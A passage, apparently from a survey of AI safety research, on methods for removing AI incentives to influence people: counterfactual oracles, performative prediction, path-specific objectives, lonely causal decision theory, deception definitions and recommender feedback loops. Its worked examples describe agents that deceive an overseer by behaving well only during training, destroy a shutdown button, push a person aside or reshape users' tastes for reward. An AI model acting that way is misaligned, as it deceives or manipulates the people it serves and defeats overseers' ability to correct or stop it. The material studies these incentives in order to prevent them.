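| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They always agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say banker, the standard agent still walked over to ask, because only hearing the answer would give it the banker's reward function. When both parents would say doctor, it avoided them and took the money. Because it hadn't asked, it gave each career half the weight, so the money still counted for 5 points. When the parents might disagree, it asked the father because he was nearer. The mother's answer is correct only because of the default policy the designers chose, so the third row partly measures how often the father's answer happens to match hers.

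Real people also change their minds for good reasons. Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. A counterfactual agent can also have an incentive to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcibly interrogate the user to learn their preferences sooner.

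### When the unread answer is wrong for its readers

The counterfactual oracle's answers are right for a world in which nobody reads them, but in deployment people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was hidden, a company earned its basic profit, between 0 and 25. If investors and customers read the forecast, it earned 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a basic profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 therefore earned 7.8 when the forecast was read.

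The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. By the paper's formula, even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts. It would typically miss by about 4, on profits that average 12.5 when nobody reads the forecasts. Developers can measure the mismatch the same way in real use, by recording how published answers turn out but never training on the results.

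*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. One of its examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody reads a forecast, and each percentage point by which a published forecast of heads exceeds 50% raises the chance of heads by 0.2 percentage points. Three different forecasts could then each reasonably be called right.

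| Forecast of heads | Real chance once people read it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, correct if nobody reads it | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, correct once people read it | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, lowest error after publication | 77% | 0.183 |

Perdomo and colleagues call the 75% forecast *performatively stable* and the 83% forecast *performatively optimal*. The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads by almost 7 points, because a higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Training a system to minimise its error on published forecasts therefore rewards it for exaggerating, like the oracle that starts the bank run. The counterfactual forecast is 4 points too low, but an oracle scored this way gains nothing by steering the coin.

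In general, suppose the chance of heads is μ away from 50% when nobody reads the forecast, and readers move it further from 50% by ε times the forecast's own distance from 50%. The three forecasts are then μ, μ/(1 − ε) and μ/(1 − 2ε) away from 50%. If readers have little effect, ε is small and the three forecasts are nearly equal, so the counterfactual answer is good enough.

If readers have a large effect on the outcome, the value of the answer depends on why they asked. Someone who wants a warning may prefer the counterfactual answer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. The patient needs to know what would happen without the warning, and if the warning works, the forecast will not come true.

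An answer scored as if nobody had read it can be useless to someone who has to act on the actual outcome. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges a higher interest rate to loan applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. A forecast of what would happen if nobody had read it doesn't give the bank the risk of default at the rate it is about to charge. If no one would have made the loan without the forecast, there is no default to predict.

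The answer can even do harm. Suppose the customers in the earlier example had assumed their bank was completely safe, and reading the honest forecast of 5% was enough to start a run. The oracle would have no reason to cause the run or to avoid it, and training would never correct the mistake, because the forecast is scored as if nobody had read it.

One response is to retrain the system repeatedly on what happened after each round of published forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable forecast if the scoring formula is sufficiently well behaved and small changes in the model have small enough effects on people. For the company with a basic profit of 6, the forecasts would be 6, 7.8, 8.9 and so on towards 10.5, where forecast and profit agree. But this brings readers' reactions back into the training data. In the bank example, a system that began by forecasting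 99% would also have its forecast confirmed every time.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation, are working on a predictor that takes its readers into account but has no stake in how they react. It is part of *Scientist AI*, a system meant to explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents.

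Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, draw on the counterfactual oracle but ask how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer q, for many values of q, rather than what will happen if nobody reads the answer. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such questions is still an open problem. This is difficult partly because we can observe only what follows from the answer the system actually gave.

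In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the predictor to learn from a fixed collection of past records. Nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how accurate they proved after release, which is a less obvious path for influence. Developers may later add observed effects of the predictor's answers to the data for a new training run, as ordinary records.

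The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. A published probability q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate that y will happen given the context x, and "do" means treating the answer as something set from outside, not as evidence about the world. For the coin, the only consistent forecast is 75%, which is right for people who read it. For the bank with calm customers, both 5% and 99% are consistent. The predictor does not choose between them. A separate program, the scaffold, does so by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm.

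Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, agrees that oracles should answer for the world in which people read their answers, but wants to avoid anyone having to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. In his example, forecasts that a start-up has a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success would each come true if published, so whoever picks one partly decides the company's future. Heitzig's oracle reports a range fixed by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without any forecast to the consistent forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly. If the start-up would have a 40% chance without a forecast, the range would be 10% to 40%, and the founder would not learn that a forecast of 90% could also have come true. Heitzig's alternative range includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but the founder would learn very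 little from a range of 10% to 90%.

The choice seems less dangerous in Bengio and colleagues' design than in an ordinary oracle, because it sits in a program that people can read and not in a trained network. That helps only if the network's estimates are honest, since a predictor that understated the harm of one forecast could still steer the scaffold towards it. Bengio and colleagues address this with a bound:

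P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · r

Here r is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and C is how much training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that r is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C stays small because nothing in training selects for those errors. If r were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million, but nobody has measured either number for a working system. They also say their formal version of the training rule is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Their guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact, as the two copies forecasting the bank's failure would.

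## Path-specific objectives: leaving effects through people out of the sum

Hiding an answer works for an oracle, but a delivery robot or a news feed has to act among people and respond to what they do. With a *path-specific objective*, the agent observes people as they really are but calculates each option's reward as though its choice would not change them. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for any part of the world that an agent could benefit from influencing but should leave alone.

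### Delicate state

The method first divides the world into two parts. The *robust state* contains the things an agent may influence for gain, such as a robot's own position. The *delicate state* contains the things it should not use as a means to an end, such as a person's political beliefs. A part of the world is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate influence can easily harm it.

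Subtlety has several sources. There may be no ethical ranking of the possible values, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine, as with political views. Designers may be unable to write down the ranking they have in mind, or unable to enforce it because the agent can alter the program meant to penalise it. The law may forbid the reward. For example, a trading agent rewarded for moving a share price would be manipulating the market. Designers may also want the agent to keep to its role, as judges do when they apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

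Leaving the delicate state out of the reward is not enough, because that state can still affect things that earn reward, just as a reader's beliefs affect clicks.

### The formula

A path-specific objective combines two courses of events in one calculation. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of what a student's test score would be if moving a lecture online affected the score only through attendance. The calculation uses the attendance that the online lecture would have had and leaves everything else as it would have been in the classroom. Farquhar and colleagues do roughly the reverse, letting the action affect everything except the delicate state.

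The agent picks the action a that maximises

V(a) = E[U(a, π, Z_ā)]

where

- U is the total reward from now on;
- π is the policy the agent expects to follow in later steps;
- ā is a default action, such as waiting;
- Z_ā is the course the delicate state would take if the agent did ā;
- E averages over chance events.

An ordinary agent maximises E[U(a, π, Z_a)], where the delicate state Z_a results from the action itself. The two formulas differ only in the subscript on Z. Strictly, the objective is this value minus the value of the default action, but subtracting the same number from every option does not change which is best.

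In a causal diagram, the change deletes every arrow through which the action could affect the delicate state. This leaves no directed path from the action through that state to the reward, so by the theorem described earlier, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

### Pushing someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives late and gets a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but someone is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can push them in. The delicate state here is the person's position.

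| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Pays 1 and ends | Pays 1 and ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Pays 10 and ends |
| Push | Person falls in; pays 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent compares a reward of 1 for the long path with 0 + 10 for pushing the person and then taking the short path, so it pushes. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay where they are now even if pushed. Pushing and then taking the short path therefore counts as 0 + 0, and the agent takes the long path.

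If the person has already fallen into the river by accident, the agent observes this, and its calculation treats them as staying there whatever it does. The short path is now worth 10, so the agent takes it. The agent responds to the fall even though it had no reason to cause it, and it has no reason to pull the person out.

In a world this simple, designers could just penalise pushing. Farquhar and colleagues use a penalty of 11 points to evaluate the agents, but none of the agents sees it. They also test an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step.

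| Agent | Actual reward | Reward as the path-specific objective counts it | Reward after the penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific, never errs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, errs 10% of the time | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the erring agent pushes the person in about 5% of runs. It then usually collects the 10 points, which offset part of the penalty. If it had taken the long path even in those runs, it would have scored only about 0.5 after the penalty.

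In the first column of figures, the clumsy agent earns more than the careful one because its accidents open the short path. If developers trained several path-specific agents and kept the one with the highest actual reward, they would be selecting for clumsiness and restoring the influence path that the objective had cut. They need to use the path-specific score to choose between agents as well as to train them.

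The method is meant for cases where no such penalty is available. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a feed that suggests five posts in a row and tries to maximise clicks. The user leaves the site if they don't click a post. They have a 50% chance of clicking each post about cats. They have only a 40% chance of clicking a first post about pandas, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every panda post after that. Five panda posts earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn 0.97. If the user's tastes are held as they were at the start, the panda posts earn only 0.66 clicks, so a path-specific feed shows cats, without anyone having to decide how fond of pandas the user ought to be.

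### Three baselines

The default action provides the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to work out what the delicate state would do under it.

| Baseline | Assumed course of the delicate state | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | What would follow if the agent behaved in some harmless way | A simulation of the whole system good enough to run that policy |
| Rule for the state | Whatever a fixed rule predicts from its previous value | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
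| Frozen state | It stays as it is | A measurement of it, and little change over the period |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and the other two rough substitutes. The choice matters when people would have changed even without the agent's influence. If the person on the path is about to leave, an agent with a frozen baseline still sets off on the long path at once. An agent that can simulate what happens while it waits can predict that the path will clear, and can wait for the 10 points.

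Designers must choose a baseline that does not depend on anything the current action affects, or the agent could gain by influencing the baseline. As with the model of a user's preferences described earlier, an estimate that designers keep updating with data from the feed's own users would break this rule.

Farquhar and colleagues' frozen baseline also restarts at each decision from the person's current state. This lets the agent respond to someone who has fallen in the river, but any change the agent causes by accident becomes part of the starting point for the next step. A baseline fixed at a user's original tastes would avoid that but would become increasingly outdated.

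### Why experiments cannot settle the sum

When an action's effects unfold over several steps, even perfect experiments may not be enough to determine the objective's value. This can happen when the action changes something that then affects both the delicate state and the reward.

Suppose a feed can show a news story or, by default, a recipe, and each would keep half the users on the site for an hour. An hour on the site changes a user's opinions, and users click an advert if they have stayed that long and hold the changed opinions. Opinions are delicate, but time on the site is not. To value the news story, the designers need to know how many users would click if each stayed as long as the story would keep them but held the opinions they would have had after the recipe. Only users whom both posts would have kept for an hour would click.

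If the same half of users would stay whichever post they saw first, the answer is 50%. If one half would stay only for the story and the other half only for the recipe, the answer is 0%. The two cases give identical results in every experiment, because each user can see only one post first. The calculation would need time on the site to have two values at once, one for working out clicks and one for working out opinions.

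A simulator solves this by running the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers, once for each post. Without a simulator, designers need an assumption. For example, if they assume that staying for the story is statistically independent of staying for the recipe, the answer is 25%. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a poor estimate removes the incentive to manipulate people, provided the assumed opinions do not depend on the action. On this account, a bad assumption only makes the feed less useful.

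Medical statisticians face the same difficulty. In *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026) develop rules for choosing each patient's treatment that can leave out one causal path. They cite an earlier rule for HIV treatment that maximises the effect on immune cell counts while holding patients' adherence at what it would have been under a reference treatment. Farquhar and colleagues' single-step case is identifiable because they assume that the chance influences on different parts of the world are independent. Independence is less plausible for patients, so even with only one decision per patient, Dolmatov and colleagues need a strong extra assumption, which often amounts to the omitted factor being unrelated, on average, to the other factors the treatment works through. They therefore recommend such rules for cases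 where that link is known to be weak, which is seldom true of the link between a person's opinions and everything else they do online.

### Earlier cuts in the same terms

The cuts that Farquhar and colleagues treat as versions of one operation differ in their delicate state and their baseline.

| Method | Delicate state | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The feedback the agent receives | Another action drawn from the agent's own policy |
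| Counterfactual rewards | The reward function people provide | A fixed harmless policy |
| Frozen model of a user's preferences | The user's preferences | Frozen state |
| Judging future plans by the current reward function | The reward function | Frozen state |

They also include context swapping, a method for recommender systems that moves agents between groups of users. Simulated crowds that cannot see the robot also fit the scheme, with the robot's absence as the default. Recorded traffic fits less well because it shows how drivers behaved around another car.

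Decoupled approval is the only entry in the table whose baseline comes from the policy in training. If that policy already persuades its overseer often, the baseline also includes frequent persuasion, which is why, as found earlier, persuasion could reinforce itself once it was frequent enough. The other baselines stay fixed while the agent learns, but they may not match what people would do now.

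*MONA* removes incentives based on when an effect occurs rather than on what it affects. It uses the same graphical test to prove that, when choosing an action, its agent has no instrumental control incentive over anything after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces, which can include a person. A path-specific objective can remove that incentive too, while letting the agent plan many steps ahead through the robust state.

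### Stability

None of these methods discourages side effects. Suppose the agent by the river is carrying a ladder, and turning round quickly saves a second but knocks the person into the water. The time saved counts in the agent's favour because it does not depend on where the person ends up, and the fall does not count against the agent, so the path-specific agent will turn quickly.

The method's safety therefore depends on stability. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. In their example from computing, making users type a phrase before they delete a project prevents accidents but does not stop a vandal, while a secret password guards against both. A path-specific objective makes the agent behave like an ordinary user instead of a vandal, so it is enough only where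 ordinary use does no harm.

One bad outcome under normal behaviour shows that a system is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable. Anything that can be manipulated will be harmed by some behaviour, so stability is a matter of degree. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to assume stability for things that engineers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences. The second suggestion is weaker because those pressures partly cancel by pointing in different directions, while a single feed used by millions of people could push them all the same way. Farquhar and colleagues also raise the possibility that the posts a user finds most interesting are the ones that would radicalise them, in which case a feed with no incentive to change the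 user's views would still choose those posts.

Ties are a related problem. Under the path-specific objective, pushing someone into the river gains the agent nothing, but it isn't penalized either. If rewards are not discounted and steps carry no penalty, pushing first and then taking the long path scores 1, the same as taking the long path directly. An agent that broke the tie the wrong way would find the person in the river at the next step and take the short path. A small penalty for every action would break the tie in this case, but in a more complicated world, many harmful actions may incur almost no penalty.

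### When the data never separate the two

Armstrong and Gorman argue that influence without an incentive can be systematic and can look just like the manipulation designers meant to remove. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players in order to sell them equipment. Losing to a strong opponent with an expensive weapon convinces a player that the weapon is worth buying.

The designers try to prevent this by predicting purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, and only the ranking differs. When the designers restore the original ranking, the game predicts that the player will buy the cheap sword either way, so it gains nothing by showing the player the expensive one.

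If the item is an expensive mace instead of the flashy sword, watching an opponent use it changes the player's ranking and also teaches them how to fight with a mace. The designers hold the ranking fixed but let the skill change, so the game must predict what someone would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still ranked it no higher than the sword. Its data include no such player, and they fit two explanations equally well, one in which ranking drives purchases and one in which skill does. If the game has learned the second, restoring the original ranking has no effect, and it keeps matching beginners with mace-wielders.

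More data may help less than hoped, because the few players who learn the mace without coming to rate it more highly are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and whose choices then determine how the game treats every player.

One of the researchers who developed the incentive test agreed in reply that the lack of an incentive to influence something does not protect it from side effects, especially when it is statistically linked to the reward. They had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger went further, since the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the player, and the researcher acknowledged that there might be subtleties there. Farquhar and colleagues later cited the objection as one reason stability matters.

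The new name makes clear what the theorem means, but the mace example also shows an estimation problem. The theorem describes an agent that uses the edited causal model correctly. A trained network must extrapolate to combinations that were not in its training data, and it can use a permitted variable as a proxy for the forbidden one. There is therefore less reason to believe that a poor estimate only makes an agent less useful.

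Designers could also treat skill as delicate. But the commenter who described the cats and pandas finds that each further variable held fixed leaves the game less able to choose opponents who will increase sales, until it might as well choose them at random.

### Deciding what is delicate

The mace example shows that deciding which variables to treat as delicate is partly a technical matter, because closely related variables may need to be treated as delicate together. Farquhar and colleagues also call it a complicated ethical decision. In their simulation of a news feed, they treat users' tastes as delicate but not users' loyalty to the service, because a feed may earn loyalty by serving people well. Someone worried about compulsive use might treat loyalty as delicate too.

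Designers also need a causal diagram with sensible variables and some way to observe them. Beliefs are harder to measure than position.

Defining the delicate state broadly removes good influence along with bad, just as using crowds that cannot see the robot does. For example, a tutor would gain nothing by teaching if its pupils' beliefs counted as delicate. The formalism lets designers choose which arrows to delete, so they can be more selective. In the river example, they could keep the path that runs through the person's decision to step aside and delete the one that runs through force. But they would have to model that decision separately and find a way to tell free agreement from agreement out of fear.

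When the delicate state is what people want, designers would still have to choose a baseline, even with a perfect model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change and can be influenced. Each definition either permits influence the person may not want or is too cautious.

### Ignoring a channel

The idea predates the term "path-specific objectives". *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised Chris Olah's suggestion of choosing an action A to get a good outcome C while ignoring the effect that runs through B. B might be the program that computes the agent's reward, or a button that shuts the agent down.

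Taylor's baseline is whatever B does under the agent's own choice of actions. This makes the definition circular, and the agent may have to randomise to satisfy it. In one example, the agent is rewarded for each paperclip if nobody presses its shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Pay if not pressed | Pay if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
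| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and earns 9. Taylor's agent treats the button as outside its control, and the only stable solution is to toss a coin between shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips. The button then has a 50% chance of being pressed, and each option seems to be worth 5. The objective has removed the reason to destroy the button, but the agent earns 0 every time, because shutting down leaves the button unpressed and making paperclips gets it pressed. This is an extreme case of deployment mismatch, which designers can measure by comparing the return the agent expects with the return it gets. A reader of Taylor's post gave a simpler game with the same flaw, in which the agent expects 0.5 and always receives 0.

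*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests treating B as independent of the action, which requires assuming a distribution over actions. Farquhar and colleagues use a default action for a similar purpose. If the default is that nobody presses the button, the path-specific agent makes its 10 paperclips and leaves the button alone, so people can still switch it off.

### Reasoning as if no one will react

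In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) put the cut inside the agent's reasoning and extend it to every other agent. They start from causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects. In *lonely* causal decision theory, or LCDT, the agent first deletes the last link in every causal chain that runs from its choice to a decision by anyone else, including its future self. It still has an accurate picture of how others behave, but while deciding, it assumes they will do what it already expected of them, whatever it chooses.

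Shimi and Hubinger wanted to rule out deception without having to define it. They consider an agent that cannot tell whether it is in training under an overseer or already in use. Misbehaving in training earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, while misbehaving after training earns 4, so an agent that plans ahead has reason to behave well until the overseer is gone. An LCDT agent assumes its conduct cannot affect the overseer's reaction, so it has no reason to wait. It misbehaves at once, where the developers can see and correct it.

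Shimi and Hubinger admit that LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent cannot ask someone to open a door, because it does not expect the request to have any effect. For the same reason, if a human overseer rates its actions, it is indifferent between them. Shimi and Hubinger propose using it instead to imitate an idealised adviser, a simulated person who can consult further simulated people. Its score then depends on how closely its answer matches the adviser's, so it does not have to influence anyone.

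The discussion below the post raised deeper problems. Suppose an LCDT agent can burn a kite that someone is flying, and initially expects that person to steer left, steer right or wave their arms angrily, each with a probability of one third. LCDT requires the agent to decide as if burning the kite would not change those probabilities. The agent therefore expects the kite to be gone, but also expects a two-thirds chance that the person will keep steering it. Hubinger accepted this inconsistency because it arises only when the agent makes a decision and does not stop it from learning an accurate model of the world.

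A more practical objection was that such an agent would do any amount of harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere, because its calculation leaves out harm that works through other people's decisions. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to make an agent that never deceives, not one that is already safe. If the agent would do something terrible, it will do it in training, and developers can then change the agent. That is reassuring only if the training environment contains nothing the agent could seriously damage.

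The agent can also bypass a person's decision without influencing it. If someone is about to choose between two buttons, the agent can swap the wires behind them. The person's choice is unchanged, but the agent decides the result. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, but this again helps only if somebody notices it.

With LCDT, designers don't have to decide what is delicate, but they do have to identify every agent in the world model. If the model represents a person as a collection of small mechanisms, none of which is an agent, LCDT cuts no causal links to that person and the incentive to deceive them returns.

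### Deception

Path-specific objectives can target deception more narrowly. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and two colleagues proposed a definition of deception based on causal diagrams. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) summarise and test it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. An effect is intentional if the agent would have been content with a different policy had that effect been guaranteed anyway.

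In their first game, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It can hold its ground or retreat. An attacker sees which it does, but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for holding when strong or retreating when weak.

Without any safeguard, the weak defender bluffs by holding its ground. The attacker stays away, and the defender earns 2. An honest retreat would bring an attack and earn 1. Sahbane and colleagues apply the path-specific objective by removing the link from the defender's action to the attacker's decision during training. Only the point for suitable behaviour then depends on what the defender does, so a weak defender retreats. The defender's average score over many games falls slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8, while the attacker is right every time, up from 90% of the time.

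The defender is honest here partly because of how the designers assigned the points. If a weak defender also preferred to hold its ground, the path-specific defender would always do so, and the attacker would be misled as before. This would no longer count as deception under the definition, because the defender would not be holding its ground in order to affect the attacker. Leaving out the effect through the attacker removes the intention to deceive, but it does not control whether the attacker forms a false belief, just as it does not control other side effects.

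The second game shows how the cut can do harm. The trained agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and its partner bets on the number. The agent usually gains when the partner is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. All of the agent's reward comes through the partner's decision, so when that link is removed, every signal scores the same and the agent learns nothing. The partner has to guess and has a one in three chance of being right, whereas an honest signal would have made it right every time.

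Sahbane and colleagues compare this with *shielding*, in which a program checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games because it distinguishes honest signals from false ones, while the path-specific objective removes both. But the checker examined every possible situation in a tiny game, had access to the partner's fixed policy, and started from a policy already known to be safe. None of that is available for a language model talking to the public. The path-specific objective only requires designers to know which link to cut.

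Both methods act on the policy that training selects, but a trained agent's behaviour can still generalise badly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of diagram to study agents that answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. An agent that reports what it believes and an agent that predicts what its evaluator would accept can give identical answers throughout training, but their answers differ later on questions where the evaluator would be wrong.

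The proof covers honesty, not path-specific objectives in general, but a similar gap exists for them. As long as training contains only that river, an agent that ignores people's positions when it plans earns the same reward as one that has merely learned to take the long path whenever someone is in the way.

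## Recommender systems that change what their users want

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, usually based on what that person clicked before. Its choices also change people. Someone who sees a lot of football may come to like football more, and someone who sees little of interest may leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for cases like these, in which a learning program's behaviour changes the data it later receives.

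Such shifts can raise the program's score. In the earlier example, a feed got about twice as many clicks by making users fond of pandas as it would have by showing them the cats they first liked. Users who click on every panda post are also easier to predict. A feed can also gain by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, because its average accuracy rises when they leave.

### How far ahead the system looks

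Changing someone's tastes often loses clicks at first, so whether it raises the total reward depends on how many later clicks count in training. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would want more of them if they converted him. The feed loses 100 points for the first conspiracy post and earns 100 for each later one, so its total is zero after two posts and positive from the third onwards. A feed that counted only the next click would not show Bob the first post.

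But looking only one click ahead encourages clickbait, which earns a click now and makes users trust the service less later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. Boredom is a similar delayed harm. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an economic model by Samsun Knight in which a platform predicts people's choices accurately while repetition makes the service less satisfying. The science news site PsyPost describes simulated recommenders that correctly allowed for changing tastes but still repeated familiar items until users were bored, because they evaluated results over too short a period. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the reward for some kinds of influence, but it also leaves the delayed harm from other kinds out of the evaluation.

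### Evidence from real users

Field studies show that recommenders change people, but they do not show that recommenders do so because the change raises their reward. The most detailed recent evidence concerns politics. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The switch had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on hostility between the parties.

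Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which matches an earlier null result from Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already caused.

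Controlled experiments also find that recommender systems influence their users. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 participants in which simple changes to how a feed sampled and ranked posts affected what people came to believe. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports that recommendations changed how much people liked songs, particularly when they trusted the system, and that they trusted accurate systems more. Improving a recommender's accuracy may therefore also increase its influence.

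Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied the feedback between users and a recommender on a short-video platform. The platform sent reminders to sleep to reduce late-night viewing, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo and colleagues argue that evaluations usually treat such interventions as fixed nudges and ignore that the recommender keeps learning from how users respond.

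The measured gains from more advanced training are small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that live tests of components of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender changed watch time by less than 1%. Watch time doesn't measure how much the system changed users' tastes. Testing whether a platform exploits the incentive to change what users want would require training one feed with the influence path and another without it, then comparing their effects on real users. None of these studies did that, so the evidence about incentives comes from simulation.

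### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. They call it *revealed* if the training method would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise. A feed that learns only from the next click may have a hidden incentive to change its users. An engineer can reveal that incentive by changing the training method, even if the feed is still scored the same way.

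To detect this, Krueger and colleagues built two *unit tests*, environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on an incentive if training reveals it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so guessing zero for each minimizes its error in the current round. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. That guess adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes the other number's variance later. When that variance is above 0.25, the learner can reduce its total error by making the other number predictable.

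The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a whole point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the learner is trained only on the current round's score, which is always higher if it defects. Cooperating represents investing in a change to the environment, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

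Simple learners nearly always passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on the current round, but the copying step favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier investments. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent copying.

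Some learners failed even when the copying step ran after every round and used only that round's reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to receive the extra point, and the copying step therefore favors cooperators. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can fail in the same way without any copying. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only when Krueger and colleagues gave it a particular starting memory and first state.

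A company could reveal the same incentive by accident if it trains its feed on the next click but keeps whichever version retains the most users over a month. Choosing between versions this way has the same effect as the copying step.

### Moving learners between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, in which each learner works in its own copy of the environment and moves to another copy after every step. If a learner changes one group of users, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. When there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns before selection to a group it has changed.

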